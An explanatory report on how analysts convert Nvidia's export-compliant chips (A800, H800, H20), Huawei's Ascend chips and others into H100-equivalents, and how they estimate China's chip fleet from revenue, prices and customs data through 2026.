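# Converting export-compliant AI chips into H100-equivalents: methods, cluster economics and disagreements

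## The capped chips and the specifications that matter

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted which AI chips companies may sell to China. Nvidia, the American firm that dominates the market, responded by making chips for Chinese customers, mainly the A800, the H800 and the H20. These are compliant chips, meaning accelerators whose maker reduced their specifications to meet the export limits in force at the time of sale. To estimate how much computing power China has, analysts need to add these chips to others of quite different strength. They usually convert them all to H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would match the hardware on a stated measure. The H100 is an uncapped chip that Nvidia released in 2022.

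One million H20s count as about 150,000 H100s when measured by peak arithmetic, the most operations per second that a chip can perform on paper, but as about 1.2 million when measured by memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory. An H20 performs at most 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, against the H100's 989 trillion, and reads its memory at 4.0 terabytes per second, against the H100's 3.35. The totals differ eightfold because Nvidia sharply reduced the H20's arithmetic speed and gave it faster memory than the H100 has. Which total fits a given question depends on what the AI work involved demands of a chip.

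### What an accelerator does

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. To produce output, a computer multiplies the input by these weights layer by layer, so nearly all of the work is multiplying large tables of numbers. An accelerator is a processor that specialises in this work. Its silicon die carries thousands of arithmetic units, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory next to the die hold the weights and intermediate results. The chip copies numbers from memory onto the die, multiplies and adds them, and writes the results back. Large models need many accelerators, so each chip also has links to its neighbours. The four specifications that matter most here are peak arithmetic, memory capacity, memory bandwidth and interconnect.

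A chip's peak arithmetic speed depends on the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100 and the H20, perform twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. Shorter formats usually cause more calculation errors, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of more than 180 accelerators, reports that developers have nonetheless been moving to shorter formats.

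Nvidia's datasheets often list a "sparse" peak, which is double the "dense" one and holds only if half of the weights are zero in a regular pattern. Large models rarely meet that condition, so analysts normally use the dense figures. The H100's sparse 16-bit peak is 1,979 trillion operations per second. Comparing that with the H20's dense 16-bit peak makes the H20 look half as strong as it is relative to the H100.

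Memory capacity limits the size of the model a chip can hold. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 70 gigabytes at 8 bits. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the 16-bit version needs two chips. The 8-bit version fits on one, leaving 10 gigabytes for everything else the chip has to store, such as the running record of a user's conversation.

Memory bandwidth is easiest to understand as the time a chip takes to read its entire memory. An H100, at 3.35 terabytes per second, takes about 24 milliseconds. An H20 has more memory (96 gigabytes) but reads it faster, so it also takes about 24 milliseconds. In that time, the H100 could perform about 24 trillion 16-bit operations and the H20 about 3.6 trillion.

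Interconnect means the links that carry data between chips. Nvidia's own link, NVLink, connects the accelerators within a server, usually eight of them, and a slower network connects the servers. When Nvidia reduced the interconnect speed of its chips for China, it slowed NVLink. The company quotes NVLink speed as the sum of both directions, so an H100 rated at 900 gigabytes per second can send 450 while it receives 450.

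### Training, prefill and decode

Training sets the model's weights. A computer feeds the model a batch of text, measures how badly it predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one), and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would improve the predictions. Large training runs repeat this over trillions of tokens. A chip uses each weight it reads from memory for many tokens at once, so its arithmetic units usually limit the speed. A large run also uses thousands of chips that have to exchange results at every step, so its speed also depends on the interconnect between them.

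Inference, the use of the finished model, has two phases. In the first, prefill, the model processes the whole input at once. If a user submits a 10,000-token document, all 10,000 tokens can pass through each layer together, so the chip does a lot of arithmetic for each weight it reads, much as in training.

In decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the previous one, so the chip must read the weights again at every step. It does comparatively little arithmetic with them, so memory bandwidth usually limits speed.

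IFP uses a simpler rule, in which arithmetic matters most for training and bandwidth matters most for inference. The rule works for a chatbot that writes long answers to short questions, but less well for a system that reads long documents and returns a line or two, because that job is mostly prefill, which is limited mainly by arithmetic. For such a job, an H20 is worth closer to 0.15 of an H100 than to 1.2.

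### Seven chips compared

The table gives Nvidia's figures for the versions of each chip that go into eight-chip servers, except for the B30A, where it gives reported figures. The B30A is a cut-down chip from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation that the US government never approved for sale to China. Thermal design power (TDP) is roughly the most electric power that a chip should draw under sustained load.

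| Chip | 16-bit peak, dense (trillion operations/s) | 8-bit peak, dense (trillion operations/s) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | NVLink, both directions (GB/s) | TDP (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 624 | 80 | 2.0 | 600 | 400 |
| A800 | 312 | 624 | 80 | 2.0 | 400 | 400 |
| H100 | 989 | 1,979 | 80 | 3.35 | 900 | 700 |
| H800 | 989 | 1,979 | 80 | 3.35 | 400 | 700 |
| H20 | 148 | 296 | 96 | 4.0 | 900 | 400 |
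| H200 | 989 | 1,979 | 141 | 4.8 | 900 | 700 |
| B30A (reported, not approved) | about 1,250 | about 2,500 | 144 | 4.0 | unconfirmed | unconfirmed |

The A800 differs from the A100 only in its NVLink speed, and the same is true of the H800 and the H100. An H800 therefore counts as exactly one H100 by arithmetic throughput or memory bandwidth, and counting it as less than one requires evidence that slower links reduce performance on real workloads. The H20 differs from the H100 in more ways, with 15% of its arithmetic throughput, 120% of its memory capacity and memory bandwidth, the same NVLink speed and 57% of its power draw.

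The choice of measure also matters for uncapped chips. The H200 and H100 contain the same logic die, as IFP notes, but the H100 has five memory stacks and the H200 has six of a more advanced type. An H200 therefore counts as 1.0 H100 by arithmetic performance and about 1.4 by memory bandwidth. IFP also describes the H200 as almost six times as powerful as the H20. The ratio is 6.7 by the peak arithmetic rates in the table and 1.2 by memory bandwidth, so this comparison also depends on the measure used.

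The 8-bit figures for the A100 and A800 are for whole numbers, while those for the newer chips are for floating-point numbers, which developers generally use in training. The 16-bit column is therefore safer for comparing the A100 with the H100.

Press reports described the B30A as half of a B300, the flagship Blackwell chip, so the table halves the B300's figures. The table leaves out Blackwell chips' ability to calculate with 4-bit numbers, which Hopper chips lack. IFP puts the B300's 4-bit peak at three times its 8-bit peak, and on that basis the B30A would reach about 7,500 trillion 4-bit operations per second. As of December 2025, IFP knew of no frontier company that used the 4-bit speed to train large models.

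### How the limits shaped the chips

*Wafer Wars* (Patel, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the first rule, from October 2022, as restricting only chips that met two conditions. A chip had to be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, and it had to score at least 4,800 when its peak trillions of operations per second were multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. The A100 met both conditions, with 600 gigabytes per second and a score of 4,992. A chip could avoid the rule by failing either condition, so Nvidia lowered the NVLink speed to 400 gigabytes per second and left the arithmetic performance unchanged. It shipped the resulting chips, the A800 and the H800, to China in the hundreds of thousands.

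Patel and colleagues think a chip with slightly less bandwidth could comply with the rule and perform almost identically in actual AI applications. "Slightly" understates the cuts, since the A800 lost a third of its NVLink speed and the H800 more than half. But neither lost any arithmetic performance or memory, so a job that fits on one chip would be unaffected.

In October 2023 the US government dropped the interconnect condition and kept the arithmetic threshold of 4,800, now called total processing performance (TPP). That blocked the A800 and the H800. It also limited performance density, which is TPP divided by die area, to stop buyers from getting around the threshold by linking many small, efficient chips. Patel and colleagues give the density thresholds as 5.92 for an outright ban and 3.2 for a licence requirement, each tied to certain levels of TPP. They thought these rules left Nvidia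 no room for another China chip. They wrote that padding a die with blank silicon to lower its density would not help, because the rule accounted for that. In their view, Nvidia would have to go back to something like its V100 of 2017.

Sixteen days later SemiAnalysis reported the opposite. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, described three new chips, the H20, L20 and L2, that were just within the limits on both performance and density. The H20 keeps a full-size Hopper die but gives up most of its computing power. Its TPP of 2,368, divided by a die area of about 814 square millimetres, gives a density of 2.9. The 2023 rule didn't limit this chip's memory or links, so Nvidia could give the H20 the H100's full NVLink speed and more memory than the H100 has. Before mass production had begun, Patel and colleagues wrote that one of the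 new chips, which they identified in their headline as the H20, would be over 20% faster than the H100 in language-model inference. The H20's memory bandwidth is 19% higher than the H100's, which is close to that figure.

The H20 needed no export licence until April 2025, when the Trump administration halted exports of AI chips to China by requiring a licence for them. Becher writes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that three months later the administration told Nvidia that H20 shipments could resume. The chip still needed a licence, and IFP reports that by December 2025 the US government had approved only limited quantities. By then Chinese regulators had banned H20 imports, ostensibly to promote domestic chips.

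Attention had meanwhile moved to stronger chips. In November 2025 President Trump refused to let Nvidia sell the B30A, but in December he allowed sales of the H200. The H200 is not a compliant chip in this report's sense, because Nvidia did not reduce any of its specifications and its TPP is more than three times the 2023 threshold. In January 2026 the US government changed its licensing policy to allow case-by-case review of H200 applications, subject to security conditions. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, warns that these conditions are hard to audit or enforce once the chips are in China.

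### Where exports stand in December 2026

On July 14, 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that H200 exports to China had so far been minimal, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By then, the obstacle was partly Chinese import restrictions. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that Beijing had begun to admit limited numbers. Each buyer was understood to have U.S. permission for up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

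Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on November 17 that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She said it had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter that ended on October 25 and that its forecast included none. She gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The H20 is a Hopper chip that needs a licence, so her statement covers it too. As of early December 2026, then, Nvidia is shipping neither the H20 nor the H200 to China, although Washington has approved ten Chinese companies as H200 buyers.

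The chips already delivered remain in use, but it is unclear how many of them are H200s. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and around 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Kress's revenue figure of $2.4 billion, which would come to only $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of that stock as sales, or the number is too high. The number matters for any estimate of China's fleet, meaning all the chips of the stated types that the country or its companies hold, wherever they are, because 600,000 H200s equal about four million H20s in peak arithmetic performance.

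A new American rule affects chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, announced it to stop companies from getting around the limits by using data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). Since November 19 a supplier has needed a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million, equal to about 760 H100s or 5,070 H20s. The threshold counts only arithmetic performance, so an operator could serve Chinese customers from several thousand H20s, with more total memory bandwidth than 5,000 H100s, without reaching it.

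## Counting in H100-equivalents by peak arithmetic

The usual way to convert a fleet into H100-equivalents takes account only of how fast each chip can do arithmetic. The definition that most analysts follow is in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database of accelerator sales. For each type of chip, an analyst divides the chip's dense 8-bit peak by the H100's, multiplies the result by the number of chips, and then adds up the types:

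H100e = N₁ × (P₁ ÷ 1,979) + N₂ × (P₂ ÷ 1,979) + …

N chips of one type equal N × (P ÷ 1,979) H100-equivalents (H100e), where P is that type's dense 8-bit peak in trillions of operations per second and 1,979 is the H100's peak. The fraction in brackets is the chip's conversion rate. For the H20 it is 296 ÷ 1,979, or about 0.15, so nearly seven H20s make one H100e. For the A800 it is 624 ÷ 1,979, or about 0.32, and for the H800 it is exactly 1.

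*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the ChinaTalk newsletter, applies this formula to the chips that Nvidia legally sold to China. About 121,000 A800s count as 38,000 H100e, 116,000 H800s as 116,000, and 1.5 million H20s as 224,000. Together, the 1.73 million chips count as 378,000 H100e. The H20s make up 86% of the chips but only 59% of the H100e total.

A chip's value in H100-equivalents depends on which version of the H100 is the denominator. Nvidia sells an SXM version for eight-chip servers and a slower PCIe card for ordinary servers. The Tübingen ML Cloud site, run for researchers at a German university, lists 8-bit peaks of 3,958 trillion operations per second for the SXM version and 3,026 trillion for the PCIe card. Both are sparse figures, so the dense peaks are half as high, at 1,979 and 1,513 trillion. Dividing by the PCIe peak instead of the SXM peak would make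 an H20 count as 0.20 of an H100 rather than 0.15.

Even specialists can mix sparse and dense peaks. In a cost comparison, IFP lists an eight-chip A100 server at 5,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which matches the sparse peak. The A100's dense peak is 312 trillion, or about 2,500 trillion for eight chips. The same list gives the dense peak for the H200 server, so the A100 looks twice as strong as it should.

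### Why 8-bit, and why the H100

Epoch chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and because a count of familiar chips is easier to grasp than a number of operations per second. Using the H20 instead would multiply every total by 6.7, so the ratios between fleets would stay the same.

The choice of 8-bit numbers could matter more. As Epoch understands it, developers now use them widely for inference, and major labs also use them for training. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes how DeepSeek trained this large Chinese language model on 2,048 H800s and did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit floating point. IFP calls 8-bit the leading format for training, but says that adoption was still at an early stage in 2025 and that developers had trained most models in 16-bit formats.

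Epoch describes H100e as an imperfect proxy based on paper specifications, but still considers operations per second the single most useful measure because performing operations is what AI chips are for. It gives 90% intervals for many of its estimates, and most of these intervals span about a factor of two. They reflect uncertainty about inputs such as sales and prices, not about whether peak arithmetic is the right thing to count. For the H20, choosing a different measure can change the result by much more than a factor of two.

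### TPP and 16-bit counts

Some analysts count in total processing performance (TPP), which the export rules define as peak trillions of operations per second multiplied by the operations' bit length. The H20's TPP is 2,368 and the H100's is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the ratio is again 0.15. Others count 16-bit operations, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) does. The H20's peak is 148 trillion of these per second and the H100's is 989 trillion, so the ratio is also 0.15.

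These measures agree because a chip usually performs twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long, which keeps operations per second multiplied by bit length the same in every format. When two chips both behave this way, the ratio between them is the same in 8-bit operations, 16-bit operations and TPP. The H100 and all the compliant Nvidia chips do, so a fleet of A800s, H800s and H20s has the same H100-equivalent count under all three measures.

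It does make a difference for some other chips. The table shows how many H100s one chip counts as under each measure.

| Chip | By 8-bit peak | By 16-bit peak | By TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| H800 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| H20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| H200 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Siyuan 590 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| B30A (reported specifications) | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.9 |

The Siyuan 590 is an accelerator from the Chinese firm Cambricon. Epoch AI found three published figures for it: 512 trillion 8-bit operations per second, 345 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a TPP of 4,493. These are inconsistent, since the 8-bit figure implies a TPP of about 4,100 and the 16-bit figure implies about 5,500. Epoch uses the 8-bit figure, which gives the lowest TPP of the three, and says the underlying evidence is uncertain.

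Converting a computing total into H100e can give a result that is off by a factor of two if the total's number format isn't stated. A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's article cited a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. (One petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.) That equals about 1.6 million H100e if the figure counts dense 16-bit operations, but about 0.8 million if it counts 8-bit operations.

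Published ratios can also differ because of rounding. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, counts in TPP and gives the H200 "over six times" the processing power of the H20, while other comparisons say nearly seven. Both round the same ratio, 6.7, which all three measures give. IFP's "almost 6x" is harder to explain, because the peak figures in its own appendix also give 6.7. IFP may have reported the increase over the H20, which is 5.7 times the H20's performance.

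### Chips with the same arithmetic: the H800 and H200

Epoch's formula counts the H100, H800 and H200 as exactly 1 H100-equivalent (H100e) each, so it doesn't reflect the H800's slower NVLink. An analyst who looked only at H100e totals would conclude that the October 2022 rule had no effect on the H800.

How much this matters depends on the share of H800s in the fleet. If, for illustration, the slower links made an H800 10% slower on real work, ChinaTalk's total of 378,000 H100e for the compliant chips would fall by about 12,000, or 3%, which is well within the uncertainty about how many chips Nvidia sold. But DeepSeek's training cluster was made up entirely of H800s, so its 2,048 chips would count as about 1,840 H100s, and any estimate of the company's training capacity would fall by the full 10%.

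The formula doesn't account for the H200's larger and faster memory. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM*, a page of specifications and commentary, says this memory makes decode materially faster. According to IFP, Nvidia reports that the H200 achieves up to twice the H100's performance in language-model inference. Part of the reason is that a large model can nearly fill an H100's memory, leaving little space for the records of users' conversations and limiting how many users the chip can serve at once.

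Treating the H100 and H200 alike is practical because Nvidia doesn't report their sales separately, so Epoch groups them together. This grouping causes no error when Epoch counts arithmetic, but if it counted memory bandwidth, it would have to guess how many of the chips were H200s.

### Chips with different number formats

The B30A is the hardest of the Nvidia chips to convert because of its 4-bit mode. Its reported 8-bit peak is 1.26 times the H100's. Its 4-bit peak, about 7,500 trillion operations per second, is three times its 8-bit peak. Because the speed triples while the length of the numbers only halves, the chip's TPP is higher in 4-bit than in 8-bit. The export rules use the highest value, 7,500 × 4, or 30,000, which is 1.9 times the H100's TPP. An analyst could also compare the B30A's 4-bit peak directly with the H100's 8-bit peak, on the grounds that each is the chip's top speed,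 and get a ratio of 3.8.

One million B30As would therefore count as 1.3 million, 1.9 million or 3.8 million H100s. IFP's estimates of the American lead have the same problem. Assuming no chip exports to China and no smuggling, IFP calculates that chips produced in 2026 would give the United States 21 times as much AI computing power as China if Blackwell chips run in 8-bit, and 49 times as much if they run in 4-bit. An earlier IFP report used TPP and estimated 31 times as much.

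The 8-bit rate is the best default because IFP knew of no frontier company that trained large models at the 4-bit speed. OpenAI used 4-bit numbers in training its GPT-OSS model, but according to IFP it mixed them with longer ones, and a Blackwell chip has to do such mixed calculations in its slower 8-bit units.

In decode, 4-bit arithmetic adds little, because a Hopper chip can also store a model's weights in 4 bits and then calculate with them in 8. That halves the data the chip has to read, which is usually the limit on decode speed. 4-bit arithmetic is most likely to matter in prefill, which is limited by arithmetic. IFP reports that companies are trying to move to models that use only 4-bit weights. For a company that succeeded, a B30A could be worth much more than 1.26 H100s during prefill.

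Counting by peak arithmetic can also overstate older and Chinese chips. Epoch's definition accepts 8-bit peaks for either floating-point numbers or integers, and the A800's 8-bit peak applies only to integers. A company that trains in 8-bit floating-point on H100s would have to use 16-bit numbers on A800s. The A800's peak is then 312 against the H100's 1,979, so an A800 is worth 0.16 of an H100, half its usual rate. Huawei's best chips also lack native support for 8-bit floating-point. McGuire notes that his TPP count leaves out the benefit of such support, and thinks including it would widen the American lead.

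For inference, 8-bit integers seem to be a fair substitute for 8-bit floating-point. In *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran DeepSeek-R1 in 8-bit integers on Huawei chips and found its accuracy comparable to that of DeepSeek's official service on 16 benchmarks. This was Huawei's own test of one model, and it didn't involve training. For large training runs in 8-bit floating-point, the halved rate is the more cautious choice.

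### Chips with disputed datasheets: Huawei's 910B and 910C

Nvidia publishes detailed specifications for its chips, but Huawei's are harder to establish. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, reviewed technical documents for the Ascend 910B and for more than 20 server products that contain Huawei's chips. It found at least four models of the 910B, with 16-bit peaks ranging from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second. Some of the documents contain apparent errors. They list two of the models with the same number of cores and the same clock speed but different peaks, 280 and 313 trillion, and CSET concluded that one of the clock speeds was a mistake.

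Huawei also changed what it counts toward peak performance. An Ascend chip has matrix units, which do most of the computation in AI, and vector units, which do simpler calculations. For the original Ascend 910 of 2019, Huawei counted only the matrix units and reported a peak of 320 trillion operations per second. For the 910B, it counted both kinds and reported 400 trillion. CSET estimates that 20 trillion of that 80 trillion increase came from counting the vector units.

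*The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such problems are becoming more common as chip designs diverge. What counts as one operation differs from chip to chip, so a given number of operations per second no longer means the same thing on every chip.

Epoch uses ranges to account for the uncertainty. It assumes a 16-bit peak of 280 to 400 trillion operations per second for the 910B and doubles this to get the 8-bit peak, which gives a conversion rate of 0.28 to 0.40 H100e per chip. ChinaTalk counts about 600,000 of these chips. Depending on the datasheet, they equal 170,000 to 243,000 H100e, a difference equivalent to almost 490,000 H20s.

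The 910C combines two processor dies in one package. Epoch found no published 8-bit peak for the chip, so it doubled the 16-bit peak of 780–800 trillion operations per second to get roughly 1,500–1,600. Zuo and colleagues report that each chip processed 6,688 input tokens per second in prefill, or 4.45 tokens per second for each trillion operations per second of peak performance. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a peak of about 1,500, and their decode results give the same answer. This peak is at the bottom of Epoch's range and makes the 910C equivalent to about 0.76 of an H100.

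The check also shows that the chips in Huawei's 2025 tests were about twice as powerful as a 910B. This had been in doubt because CSET found that Huawei's documents first listed 50 cores for the top 910C model and later only 24, which would have made it no more powerful than a 910B.

Epoch runs a simulation that repeatedly draws values from these ranges and from its range of estimates for how many chips Huawei made. For 2025, the result is 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000.

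Even a correct datasheet shows only what a chip could do at best. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C delivered 60% of the H100's performance, compared with 76% to 81% on paper. McGuire cites this result as evidence that the chip is weak at training, but Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100* reports that the researchers were testing inference, so the result doesn't show how the chip performs in training. Software is a more likely cause of the shortfall than memory bandwidth, because Tom's Hardware reports that manual tuning could improve the result, and on IFP's figures the 910C has about 95% of the H100's bandwidth.

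### What the totals are good for

H100e totals are most useful for adding up chips with very different performance. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the TPUs it makes for Google, 65% more than in the previous quarter. Measured in H100e, however, shipments doubled to 2 million because the newer chips are faster, according to Epoch AI's research overview, *AI chips*.

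The measure also allows rough comparisons between sites with different hardware. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on 910Bs and 910Cs has a capacity of 81,000 H100e. Epoch estimates that this is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. The uncertainty about Huawei's datasheets applies here too, but is far too small to explain the difference.

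An error that affects every year equally distorts totals but cancels out of growth rates. Epoch finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. But useful work may not grow at the same rate as arithmetic capacity. In November 2026 Epoch reported that 8-bit capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, while capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold according to its new Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

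The method's main weakness for Chinese fleets is how it counts the H20. ChinaTalk uses Epoch's formula throughout but acknowledges that the H20 shows the formula's shortcomings. It estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100e of computing power in total, including smuggled, domestic and rented chips. H20s contribute less than a tenth of that, but would count as 1.8 million H100s by memory bandwidth.

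## Estimating how many chips are in the fleet

Any H100e total starts with a count of chips. Nvidia has not published how many A800s, H800s or H20s it sold, so analysts estimate the numbers from revenue. The simplest estimate is for AMD's export-compliant chip, the MI308X. AMD disclosed that the chip brought in $390 million from China in 2025, and Epoch AI divides that by a price of $12,000 per chip to get 32,500 chips.

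Nvidia's chips are harder to count because the company rarely reports revenue for a single chip. It reports "compute" revenue every quarter, which covers AI chips and the servers that contain them but leaves out most of the cables and switches that connect them. Epoch's model of Nvidia's sales starts from this number.

### From revenue to chips

The model comes down to one line of arithmetic for each chip and period:

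chips sold = compute revenue × share from hardware × share from this chip ÷ average price

Compute revenue was $38.9 billion in the year to January 2024 and $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025. A little of it came from software and cloud services, so Epoch AI assumes that 95% to 99% came from hardware.

The chip's share of compute revenue is harder to establish. For the A800 and H800 together, Epoch uses about 20% through late 2023, because China made up 19% of Nvidia's data-centre sales. For the H20, it uses about 13% from February 2024 to April 2025, because China brought in about 13% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024. Both figures depend on compliant chips having about the same share of compute revenue as Chinese customers had of Nvidia's broader sales. That would be wrong if those customers bought an unusually large amount of other products, such as gaming cards.

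Epoch takes its prices from press reports and analysts. For the H20, it uses $10,000 to $15,000 in 2024 and $10,000 to $13,000 in 2025. For the A800, it uses $10,000 to $15,000, the same as for the A100. For the H800, it uses $25,000 to $35,000, because Reuters reported that an eight-chip H800 server cost about $280,000, close to the price of an H100 server. Some resellers in China asked up to $69,000 for an H800, but Nvidia didn't receive their markup, so dividing its revenue by that price would undercount the chips. Nvidia also sells some chips inside complete servers, which raises its revenue per chip, but the price ranges are wide enough to allow for this.

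Each input is uncertain, so Epoch runs a Monte Carlo simulation that draws each one at random from its range, as it does for Huawei's chips. One draw might combine a 12% share for the H20 with a price of $14,000, which gives 851,000 chips for 2024. Another might combine 14% with $11,000, which gives 1.26 million. The headline estimate is the median of the resulting chip counts, and the interval covers the middle 90%.

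If the simulation draws a new price independently for each quarter, the interval for the yearly total will be too narrow, because high and low prices tend to cancel out. Errors in the price may not cancel out this way. If the press reports all overstate the H20's price, for example, the estimate is off in the same direction every quarter. Epoch dealt with a similar problem in its model of chip smuggling by making all parts of a year share one random factor.

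### One million H20s in 2024

The usual figure for 2024 is one million H20s. In July 2024, Fortune reported a SemiAnalysis forecast that Nvidia would sell over a million of them for $12 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to make $12 billion selling AI GPUs to China* gave the price as $12,000 to $13,000 each. The $12 billion is probably the number of chips multiplied by the price, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence of how many were sold. In February 2025, Reuters reported that analysts put the year's shipments at about one million and the revenue at over $12 billion, but they may have been repeating the forecast.

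Forecasts like this can be far off. The same SemiAnalysis data had Huawei selling 550,000 of its 910B chips in 2024, whereas Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, cite reports that it made 200,000. So it helps that Nvidia's accounts lead to almost the same number of H20s:

$102.3 billion × 0.97 × 0.13 = $12.9 billion

$12.9 billion ÷ $12,200 = 1.06 million H20s

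The $12,200 is the middle of Epoch's price range for 2024. A price of $15,000 would give 860,000 chips, and $10,000 would give 1.29 million. The estimate covers Nvidia's financial year, February 2024 to January 2025, which suits the H20 because Nvidia first shipped it in February 2024. Blablová and Rahman also estimate that roughly one million Nvidia chips were legally delivered to China in 2024. They describe most of these as H800s and H20s, but the H800 had been banned for months by then, so nearly all of them must have been H20s.

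For the following quarter, the H20's share does not have to be estimated. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the three months to April 27, 2025, before the new licence requirement stopped them. At $11,400 each, that is about 404,000 chips. The two periods total 1.46 million H20s, within 3% of the 1.495 million that ChinaTalk takes from Epoch's data.

The $4.6 billion was also about 13% of that quarter's compute revenue, which matches the share that Epoch used for 2024. The match is partly luck, because the licence requirement arrived on April 9 and kept Nvidia from shipping another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter. With those included, the share would have been about 19%.

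### The reference fleet

The next table puts the periods together. The last column shows how much each count changes if the price is at one end of Epoch's range and revenue stays fixed.

| Chip | Period of sale | Price range | Central estimate | Range from price alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | late 2022 to October 2023 | $10,000–15,000 | 121,000 | 99,000–148,000 |
| H800 | late 2022 to October 2023 | $25,000–35,000 | 116,000 | 98,000–138,000 |
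| H20 | February 2024 to January 2025 | $10,000–15,000 | 1.06 million | 0.86–1.29 million |
| H20 | February to April 2025 | $10,000–13,000 | 404,000 | 354,000–460,000 |

By January 2025, Chinese customers had bought roughly one million H20s, 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s, which makes a convenient reference fleet. By peak arithmetic throughput, it comes to about 304,000 H100e. Multiplying the number of H20s by 1.5 gives the fleet as of April 2025, when H20 sales stopped.

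The true intervals are wider than those in the price column because the revenue shares are also uncertain. Applying Epoch's typical 90% interval, a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, to the reference fleet gives 670,000 to 1.5 million H20s, 81,000 to 182,000 A800s and 78,000 to 175,000 H800s. This interval is probably too wide for the H20, because Nvidia disclosed one quarter's sales. ChinaTalk estimates all of China's legal purchases of foreign AI chips at 395,000 to 570,000 H100e, a proportionally much narrower range, and attributes most of the uncertainty to the A100s that China bought before the first controls.

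The evidence for the A800 and H800 counts is weaker than for the H20 count. As far as Epoch knows, Nvidia has never reported revenue for either chip, so both counts come from China's total purchases during the year when the chips were legal. At mid-range prices, the two counts imply about $4.9 billion of sales, or 20% of roughly $25 billion. The $25 billion total is plausible for a period that ended one quarter before the end of Nvidia's $38.9 billion year.

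The split between the two chips is also uncertain, but it has little effect on the fleet's H100e total. If $1 billion of the revenue came from H800s instead of A800s, the fleet would have about 82,000 fewer A800s and 34,000 more H800s, a net loss of 48,000 chips. Its H100e total would rise by only about 8,000, because an H800 costs about 2.4 times as much as an A800 and does about three times as much arithmetic.

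### Checking the model against Nvidia's totals

In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had sold four million Hopper chips for $100 billion, and three million Blackwell chips, through October 2025. Epoch's model estimates 4.3 million Hopper chips, about 8% above Huang's figure, and 2.54 million Blackwell chips, about 15% below his figure. This is a good result for a method that relies on press reports for its prices, given that both of Huang's Hopper numbers look rounded.

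Huang's totals exclude China, however, so the test is weak evidence about the estimates for A800s, H800s and H20s. The model's 300,000 extra Hopper chips would have cost about $8.4 billion. Its shortfall in Blackwell chips suggests that this revenue came from Blackwells, a possibility Epoch mentions along with rounding and revenue from server parts. There is no particular reason to think the revenue came from H20s, but if it did, China would have nearly 700,000 more of them, since an H20 costs less than half as much as an H100. An error that is small relative to Nvidia's worldwide sales can therefore be large relative to the Chinese fleet.

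### Following the chips through customs

Trade records offer a second method, which doesn't depend on Nvidia's accounts. In October 2026 Epoch AI released a database that combines customs records with estimates of domestic production to work out where AI chips end up. It relies on nearly all advanced AI chips being packaged in Taiwan, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a news report on the release. An analyst can therefore follow exports from Taiwan to the countries that receive them.

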